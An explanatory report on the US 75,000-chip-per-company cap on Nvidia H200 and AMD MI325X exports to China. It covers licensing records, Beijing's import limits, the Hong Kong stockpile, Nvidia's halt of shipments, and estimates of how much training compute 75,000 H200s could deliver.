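# The 75,000-chip-per-company cap on Nvidia H200 exports and Chinese AI computing power

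## What is the 75,000-chip cap, and what is an H200?

In early 2026, US officials discussed capping the number of advanced AI chips that any one Chinese company could buy from American chipmakers at 75,000. The talks inside the Trump administration became public on 2 March 2026, when Bloomberg published *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, by Hawkins and King. The cap would cover the H200, a chip from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors, and the MI325X, a comparable chip from its rival AMD. Both would count toward the same 75,000, so a buyer could not double its allotment by ordering from both firms. Trump's team had already set a ceiling of about one million chips for China as a whole.

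Bloomberg attributed the figures to unnamed officials and others, and the proposal was still under discussion. AMD and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that grants export licences, declined to comment. The number did reach the licensing stage. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Alibaba was approved for exactly 75,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

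The per-company cap would constrain the largest buyers long before the national ceiling did. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had each privately told Nvidia that they wanted more than 150,000 chips. Most applications came from a handful of technology giants, and at 75,000 chips each, it would take more than thirteen companies to reach the national ceiling of a million. The officials who wanted a per-company limit were worried about concentration. A million H200s in one place would make one of the largest supercomputers in the world, whereas 75,000 would fill a mid-size data centre drawing roughly 100 megawatts, according to Hawkins and King.

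### From a ban to case-by-case licences

US restrictions on these chips date from Joe Biden's presidency. They apply to sales in China and to Chinese companies operating elsewhere, which may rent Nvidia hardware abroad but need US government permission to buy it. The Trump administration first tried to reopen trade with the H20, a weaker relative of the H200. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the Chinese government told companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Trump then considered allowing sales of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest line at the time, but several senior advisers talked him out of it. The remaining option was the H200, the best chip of the older Hopper generation.

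On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would receive a 25% cut. He also promised AMD and Intel the same treatment, but kept Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, out of the deal (Kapoor, 2025, *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*).

The US government collects the 25% payment as an import duty, because the constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips are made in Taiwan, so the government has them brought into the United States for a security review and taxes them on entry. Trump set the duty on 14 January 2026 in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls mostly on chips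 bound for other countries. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out refunds for these chips. A batch of H200s worth $1 billion at customs would therefore bring the Treasury $250 million.

BIS published the licensing terms in the same week. Until then, it had reviewed such exports under a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and moved eligible chips to case-by-case review. A chip is eligible if its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" is under 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works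 on. The H200 scores about 15,800. The MI325X scores about 20,900, which is so close to the limit that BIS seems to have set the limit to include it.

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to meet a long list of conditions, and four of them matter here.

- **Volume.** Exports of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. Sending a million H200s to China would therefore require two million American sales first. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.
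- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no stake in the sale, must confirm on American soil that the chips match the specifications in the application. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Military use.** The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons work and that no military user will get remote access to them, that is, rent time on them over a network. The buyer has to screen its customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries.
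- **Location.** Easier review applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants to install H200s in, say, Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

The location condition was a significant restriction for Chinese buyers. Hawkins and King reported that most of the early H200 applications were for use overseas, including one by Alibaba for data centres in Malaysia. The military condition is the hardest to police. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that it would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Washington had also designated, or planned to designate, three of China's four biggest technology companies as military companies, a label the firms reject. It was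 unclear how BIS would reconcile those designations with the military condition.

Neither the 75,000 nor the one million figure appears in the rule. But because officials review applications case by case, they can decline to approve more than 75,000 chips for any applicant without publishing a limit. They can also raise or drop the number without publishing the change. The per-company cap is best understood as a licensing practice, which is much less durable than a regulation.

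### What the chip does

An H200 is a processor that does enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, which is what training and running AI models requires. Training produces the model. A company feeds it trillions of words of text and, after each batch, adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. Inference is running the finished model, for example when someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter. In both cases the model handles text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than a word. A short common word is usually one token, while a long one such as "semiconductor" may take two or three. A 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens.

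Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. They measure its speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A chip runs faster when it stores each number less precisely. The FP8 format uses 8 bits per number, so it needs half the memory of the 16-bit BF16 format and is roughly twice as fast.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the H200's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Nvidia advertises figures twice as high, but those apply only when the chip uses sparsity, which means skipping calculations on zeros that engineers have arranged in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training runs rarely use it. Lenovo's guide to a server component built around the chip, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, lists both sets of figures and confirms that the speeds without sparsity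 are half the advertised ones. The table gives speeds without sparsity for the H200, its predecessor the H100 and AMD's MI325X, from the makers' own specifications.

| | H100 | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 1,307 |
| Peak speed in FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 2,615 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 256 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 6 |
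| Maximum power of the chip (watts) | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |

The H100 and the H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has better memory, which matters most for inference. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes in BF16, which an H200 can only just hold, and 70 gigabytes in FP8. The chip has to read all of the model's parameters to produce one token, so memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor) also limits how fast it can generate text. At 4.8 terabytes per second, the H200 can read the FP8 version about 69 times a second, so a single user can receive at most about 69 tokens a second, compared with about 48 on the H100.

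Spare memory also lets a chip serve more users with each pass through the parameters, because the chip has to keep every user's conversation in memory. In Nvidia's test with Llama 2, an older 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the H200 was 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The H200 handled 32 requests at once, and the H100 handled 8.

The MI325X beats the H200 on every line of the table except power, where it draws more. But AI developers have built around Nvidia's tools for years, and SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* describes the choice between the two chips as AMD's larger memory and lower hourly prices against Nvidia's software ecosystem. The proposed cap counts chips regardless of how powerful they are, so a company that filled its 75,000 with MI325Xs would get about a third more peak arithmetic and about 80% more memory than one that bought only H200s.

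The H200 has about six times the computing power of Nvidia's H20, the chip that Beijing had turned away. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has roughly two and a half times the H200's computing power, which puts it far over the threshold in the January rule. Unlike the H200, Blackwell chips can also calculate in FP4, a 4-bit format that speeds up inference further. Rubin follows Blackwell, so the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest design.

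### From one chip to 75,000

Large models need far more than one chip. Nvidia's standard server links eight H200s with fast connections, giving them 1,128 gigabytes of shared memory. 75,000 H200s would fill 9,375 of these servers. A cluster is a set of servers networked closely enough to work on a single job. If a company put half of its 75,000 chips in Beijing and half in Guangzhou, with only an ordinary connection between the sites, it would for most purposes have two clusters of 37,500 chips each.

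The servers also explain Bloomberg's estimate of 100 megawatts. The chips alone would draw 52.5 megawatts at full power, but each one also needs a share of its server's other processors, network equipment and cooling. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 1.37 kilowatts per H200, or about 103 megawatts for 75,000 chips.

No cluster runs at its peak speed for long, because chips have to wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for failed machines to restart. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. For example, an H200 that averages 400 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 over a training run has a utilisation of about 40%. Any estimate of what 75,000 chips can train depends as much on utilisation as on peak speed.

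To compare collections of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak arithmetic speed. An H200 counts as one because Nvidia's data sheet lists the same peak speed for both chips. An MI325X counts as about 1.3 and a B300 as roughly 2.5, so 75,000 H200s equal about 30,000 B300s. The measure is somewhat crude. It ignores the H200's better memory, which understates the chip's inference performance, and it leaves out FP4 performance, which overstates the H200 relative to Blackwell chips such as the B300.

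## How many chips did Chinese companies ask for, get licensed and receive?

By May 2026, suppliers had applied to sell about 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese companies, and BIS had approved 879,868. But press reports up to November suggest that only tens of thousands of H200s had reached mainland China, because the Chinese government was admitting them in small batches.

The figures for requests and licences come from normally confidential government records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Inquisitr reports that committee members voted to publish them under the Export Control Reform Act, which permits disclosure when secrecy would run counter to the national interest. In its press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee called this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.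 The records stop at 11 May, so they leave out anything BIS approved, refused or changed after that date.

### Requests

Chinese companies asked for 3,444,160 chips in total, according to *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. Alibaba and its subsidiaries asked for 948,950 of them, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, asked for 150,000. The search company Baidu asked for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

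Those four companies account for only a third of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That is probably why the committee highlighted them. ByteDance is not one of the four, so the chips it applied for are among the remaining 2.3 million. The best public guide to its demand is still Bloomberg's March report that it wanted more than 150,000 H200s.

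Alibaba's total of 950,000 is hard to reconcile with the same Bloomberg report, in which sources described 75,000 chips as less than half of what Alibaba had told Nvidia it wanted. That description suggests a figure not very far above 150,000, since 75,000 is only 8% of 950,000. Alibaba may have decided between March and May that it wanted more chips, or asked for more than it needed because it expected a cut. Applications could also count the same demand more than once, in several ways.

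The total may count some chips twice because suppliers reapplied for a different location. The January rule all but ruled out the overseas data centres that most of the early applications were for. If a supplier applied to send 100,000 chips to Alibaba in Malaysia and later applied to send 100,000 to Alibaba in China, the total would rise by 200,000, although Alibaba only wanted 100,000.

Intermediaries could also cause double counting. Caixin's total covers exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between owners inside China. If Lenovo bought 50,000 H200s, built them into servers in China and sold the servers to Alibaba, the export to Lenovo and the transfer to Alibaba could appear as two requests for the same chips. An order could also be counted twice if two suppliers competed for it.

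The 3.4 million figure is therefore best treated as an upper bound on what Chinese companies asked for. The electricity alone would have been a serious obstacle to using that many chips. Alibaba's 948,950 chips would draw about 1.3 gigawatts if they were all H200s.

### Licences

BIS began licensing slowly after the January rule allowed case-by-case review. In late February, Nvidia announced its first licence, for only a small number of H200s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that no H200s had gone to China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons wanted clearer answers and gave Lutnick a week to provide the numbers licensed and shipped.

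On 14 May, Reuters reported that the US had approved H200 purchases by 10 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, either from Nvidia or through intermediaries such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026).

The records released in November include a BIS table, dated 11 May, that lists 21 approvals for a total of 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. Nine of the approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips each, which adds up to 675,000 chips, or 77% of the total. The other twelve average about 17,000 chips each.

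| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| ByteDance | – | 150,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Other buyers | – | 457,868 | – |
| **All buyers** | **3,444,160** | **879,868** | **26%** |

Nine identical approvals are strong evidence that officials applied the 75,000 limit. But they applied it more loosely than Bloomberg had described in March, when it reported a single allotment shared between Nvidia and AMD chips. Separate licences for the two chipmakers allowed ByteDance and Tencent 150,000 chips each. In practice, BIS capped what each chipmaker could sell to a company, so a company that bought from both could have twice as many chips.

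A full second allotment, of AMD MI325Xs, adds roughly 99,000 H100-equivalents of computing power to the 75,000 from the H200s, for a total of about 174,000. But Nvidia and AMD chips need different software, so a company would normally run them as separate clusters.

#### Whom the cap constrained

Alibaba lost the most, getting 8% of the chips it applied for and, if the March figure is the better guide, less than half of what it had told Nvidia it wanted. It got only one allotment, while ByteDance and Tencent got two. ByteDance did better but still got fewer Nvidia chips than it had told Nvidia it wanted, since only half of its 150,000 chips were Nvidia's.

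It is less clear whether the cap limited Tencent. BIS approved its requests in full, as it did Baidu's and BYD's, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of Bloomberg's reporting. But Tencent's 150,000 chips are exactly two allotments. Its suppliers may well have known the limit and applied for the most that BIS would approve, in which case the cap did limit how many chips Tencent could buy. Baidu and BYD asked for much less than 75,000, so the cap made no difference to them.

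The overall approval rate does not show these differences. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said BIS had approved "about one out of every four" chips and concluded that it was not approving everything it received. Alibaba's applications account for about a third of the chips that BIS did not approve. Without them, the approval rate rises from 26% to 32%. If many of the requests were duplicates, BIS met an even higher share of actual demand.

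By May, the approvals had also used up 88% of the national ceiling of one million chips. That left enough for one more full allotment of 75,000, plus about 45,000 chips. If BIS had continued approving exports at the same pace, the national ceiling would soon have mattered as much as the per-company cap.

#### Disputes over the buyers

The four companies on the Pentagon's list received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. ServerNews reports that three of the four, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were not on the list when BIS issued the licences, because the Pentagon had withdrawn its February list and did not name them again until June. The fourth, Tencent, had been on the list since January 2025, and BIS approved more chips for it than for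 the other three combined.

Committee members also objected to some of the middlemen. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, described two firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, as suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales to them, because Mast spoke of what it would mean "if" it had. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved buyer) as low in every application. Nvidia said that its shipments were legal and that BIS had authorised them.

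None of this had yet put chips in Chinese data centres. The records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May.

### What Beijing let in

An H200 needs a US licence to be exported to China and the Chinese government's permission to enter the mainland. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must approve each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Chinese officials feared that large imports of American processors would set back the country's own chip industry, and saw the chips as a possible cybersecurity risk.

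Almost no licensed chips shipped in the first half of 2026. They had not shipped by mid-May (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversees BIS, told a House hearing that "very few" H200s and equivalent chips had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

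By then, Chinese officials had begun to relent, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The government had not settled on a total, but it might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which relays a report by the technology news site The Information. The permission was for training, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

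Such a limit would be much tighter than Washington's. If the 10 firms in the May report shared 200,000 chips equally, each would get 20,000, about a quarter of the 75,000 allowed under the U.S. cap. Under that limit, BIS could have doubled its per-company cap and no more chips would have reached the mainland.

The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. The Financial Times reported on 18 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, and that a few other companies were expecting similar shipments. The two companies had each received roughly an eighth of the H200s that BIS had licensed for them, enough to fill 1,250 servers and draw about 14 megawatts.

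Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the rest off the mainland and told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Hong Kong has its own customs border, so chips can arrive there without entering the mainland market, but US export rules treat it as part of China, and a licence for one can cover the other. The arrangement satisfied both governments but was not much use to the buyers because, as Tom's Hardware points out, Hong Kong lacks the power to run the chips. A company that kept 65,000 of its 75,000 H200s there would need about 89 megawatts for them.

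The Financial Times also reported that the US had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. That figure matches neither the 75,000 H200s in the May approvals nor the 150,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent could buy from the two makers combined. BIS may have raised the allowances after 11 May, or the newspaper's sources may have given a round number. The BIS table is an official record, so it is better evidence of what the companies could buy in May. Either way, the 100,000 was an allowance, and about a tenth of that quantity had reached each company on the mainland.

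### The chips in Hong Kong

By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Running all of them would take about 820 megawatts. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. One of Reuters' sources said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, and three said small quantities had also entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

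Prices in mainland China fit this account. At the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The price would probably not have tripled if hundreds of thousands of H200s had entered the country. Servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules still keep out of China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

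Nvidia's accounts provide another check. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The share in the previous quarter was 1%, according to ServerNews, which would be about $0.9 billion of the $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue reported by Nvidia (2026).

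Converting the sales from dollars into chips here assumes a price of $27,000 per H200, which server prices give some support. A third of the October asking price is about $300,000 per server, or $37,500 per chip, and that includes the rest of the server and the seller's margin. At $27,000, the October quarter's sales come to about 89,000 chips and the previous quarter's to about 33,000, for a total of roughly 120,000. If Nvidia passed the whole 25% import duty on to its customers, the price would be about $34,000 and the total about 98,000.

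Kessler called the deliveries "trivial" on 14 July, and the Financial Times' account suggests that they picked up in the following weeks. That could explain why the figure for the quarter to 26 July, 33,000 chips, seems high compared with his description. Even 33,000 would be only 6% of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved.

Buyers cannot have paid for most of the Hong Kong stockpile, whatever the exact price, because $3.3 billion for 600,000 chips would be just $5,500 each. Most of the chips probably still belonged to Nvidia, which records a sale only once a buyer takes control of the goods. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If all of the roughly 120,000 chips Nvidia had sold were still in Hong Kong, about 480,000 of the 600,000 there would be unsold, which is close to the Tom's Hardware figure.

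Some of them had already left Hong Kong. If "several" companies means between three and six, 30,000 to 60,000 H200s had reached the mainland through approved imports. That leaves at least about 40,000 that Nvidia had sold but had not arrived. Most were probably waiting in Hong Kong with their buyers or intermediaries.

It is unclear why the stockpile of 600,000 chips is slightly larger than the 579,868 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, even without counting the chips that had already entered mainland China. Further approvals after May would explain both the excess and the Financial Times' figure of 100,000 chips per company.

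The other puzzle is the non-refundable 25% import duty, which would come to about $3.2 billion on 480,000 unsold chips valued at $27,000 each. That is a lot to pay on goods that customers may never be allowed to import. Nvidia may have declared a lower value at customs or collected deposits from buyers. The count of 600,000 could also be too high. The sales figures are much more reliable, and they show that Chinese companies had bought only a fraction of what BIS licensed.

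The sales and delivery figures cover only Nvidia. AMD had approval for 300,000 chips but had shipped none by 11 May. When the records came out, AMD said only that it complies with US export law.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products, which include the H200, to China. Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

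Beijing's import limits are one possible reason, since Nvidia had little to gain from adding to a stockpile that its customers could not bring in. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, blamed those limits for the low sales. Politics in Washington may also have contributed. The smuggling of Nvidia chips was drawing new attention, and the day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips in other countries.

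The sales Nvidia gave up were worth about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Because of the halt, Chinese buyers can no longer get new H200s through BIS approvals, whatever limit Washington sets. The halt does not affect chips that they or their intermediaries already own in Hong Kong, because Nvidia does not need to ship those again. Beijing decides whether those chips can enter the mainland.

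## How large a model could one company train on 75,000 H200s?

A company that used all 75,000 H200s for three months to train one model could perform roughly 2×10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). That is about twenty times as much computation as went into training V4-Pro, a large model that DeepSeek described in 2026, but less than half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

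### The calculation

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing a model. It is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

An H200 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so 75,000 of them peak at 7.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they would run at about 3.0×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform 2.3×10²⁶ FLOP.

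The table starts from that case and shows how the result changes with each assumption.

| Case | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| **Base case: 75,000 H200s, BF16, 40% utilisation, 90 days** | **2.3** |
| 35% utilisation | 2.0 |
| 20% utilisation | 1.2 |
| FP8 at 30% utilisation | 3.5 |
| FP8 at 40% utilisation | 4.6 |
| 30 days | 0.8 |
| 180 days | 4.6 |
| Half the chips kept for other work | 1.2 |
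| 20,000 H200s | 0.6 |
| 10,000 H200s | 0.3 |
| 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs | 5.4 |

The 10,000-chip row is closest to what companies actually had, since ByteDance and Tencent had each received about that many on the mainland by August.

The last row covers the 150,000 chips that BIS licensed for each of those two companies, but it overstates the largest model that either could train. The Nvidia and AMD chips would normally form separate clusters, so the largest training run would be on the MI325Xs, at about 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP if AMD's chips reached the same utilisation. The second allotment therefore more than doubles a company's total computing power but increases its largest run by only about a third.

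A company could also make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But developers have to settle most of a model's design at the start, and designs improve quickly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of its newest large model, that better design, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. A company that trained for 360 days instead of 90 would do four times the arithmetic. If it instead waited nine months and then trained for 90 days with methods 2.5 times as efficient, it would get more than half the benefit and could use the chips for other work while it waited.

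### What utilisation is realistic?

Published training runs suggest that 40% is slightly optimistic. Few developers report utilisation for a whole run, but it is possible to work it out from the size of the model, the amount of text and the chip-hours. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process that token. Many recent large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model.

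DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pre-training, the main stage of training, at 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections to other chips. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours gives an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the BF16 peak.

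Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a very different design in which every parameter is active for every token, provides a second check. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. That works out to 342 trillion FLOP/s per chip, nearly identical to DeepSeek's average.

SK Telecom, a South Korean company, had more trouble, and its run is especially relevant because it used H200s. According to its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company budgeted for 384 trillion FLOP/s per chip when it planned to train a 519-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips. The baseline setup in its tests reached only 95 trillion, less than 10% of the BF16 peak. Dividing the model among the chips differently raised this to 261 trillion, and two further changes raised it to 302 trillion. Because the speed fell short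 of the plan, the company expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips to finish on time.

Even 302 trillion FLOP/s per chip appears to be higher than the average for the whole run. SK Telecom trained on about 10 trillion tokens in about 73 days. By the rule of thumb, that works out to about 200 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 20% of the peak. Interruptions and slower stages of training could explain some of the difference. The rule also leaves out some arithmetic, particularly when the model processes long texts.

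*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training on H800s. The H200 has faster connections than the H800, so the upper part of that range seems more likely for a well-run job. At 35% utilization, 75,000 H200s would do 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is a better central estimate than 2.3×10²⁶. At SK Telecom's average utilization, they would do 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP.

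#### Why FP8 helps less than it should

FP8 doubles the chip's peak speed, which is why the table shows up to 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. But DeepSeek and SK Telecom both trained with FP8 already. DeepSeek averaged only 17% of the FP8 peak, and SK Telecom's best test result was 15%.

In SK Telecom's tests, switching to FP8 made training 10.6% faster. FP8 speeds up only the arithmetic done in that format, and the chips still wait as long for data from one another. Developers also keep some numbers in more precise formats so that small errors do not build up. If FP8 halved the time for the arithmetic it covered, a 10.6% gain would mean that this arithmetic had taken about a fifth of the total time. The FP8 rows therefore show an upper limit that a company could approach only by fixing its other bottlenecks.

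### Comparison with known models

The next table compares published models with what 75,000 H200s could do at 35% utilisation. The figures for Kimi and for DeepSeek's models come from the rule of thumb, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 75,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 223 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 | 1.5×10²⁶ | 67 days |
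| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 6.4×10²⁵ | 29 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | 17 days |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, 2024 | 2.5×10²⁵ | 11 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 9 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, 2026 | about 2×10²⁵ | 9 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, 2026 | 9.7×10²⁴ | 4 days |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Alibaba, 2024 | 7.9×10²⁴ | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1.5 days |
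| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, 2025 | 3.0×10²⁴ | 1.3 days |

#### Chinese models

By the standards of the Chinese models in the table, 75,000 H200s is a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek reported that all of V3's training, including the stages after pre-training, took 2.788 million H800-hours. A cluster of 75,000 H800s would supply that in about 37 hours.

DeepSeek's newer model is larger but still small compared with what the cap allows. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). With 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP, a company could scale both up about 4.5 times and train a model with 220 billion active parameters on 150 trillion tokens, if it could find that much good text.

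*Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, similar to the figures for DeepSeek-V3. K3 is much bigger, with 104 billion active parameters according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The estimate of 2×10²⁵ FLOP for K3 assumes that Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

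Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, and its sources said the chips were H200s, according to The Next Web. Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal. At 35% utilisation, 20,000 H200s would do 2×10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks, so a cluster of that size would have been large enough to train K3. If the chips were H200s, they probably were not exported under the new licences, because Moonshot announced K3 in July, before the first sizeable licensed deliveries.

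The Qwen figure is two years old, and Alibaba has probably trained larger models since.

#### US models

The estimates for US models are less certain because their developers publish less. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". For several other models, it infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method can overestimate compute for efficiently trained models, and it put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true figure.

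Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI has identified, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI separately estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, cautioning that xAI's public statements, the main evidence, were often vague. A cluster of 75,000 H200s would supply those hours in 137 days, compared with the 223 days in the table. The two estimates are consistent only if xAI averaged about 57% of the BF16 peak, well above what DeepSeek and Meta achieved. xAI may have done part of the training in FP8, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Based on these estimates, matching Grok 4 would take between four and a half and seven and a half months.

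A 90-day training run on 75,000 H200s would have set a record for training compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The largest US training runs have probably used much more compute than Grok 4's, though few figures are public. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would have grown roughly tenfold in the 17 months from Grok 4's release in July 2025 to December 2026, to about 5×10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would take 75,000 H200s about six years.

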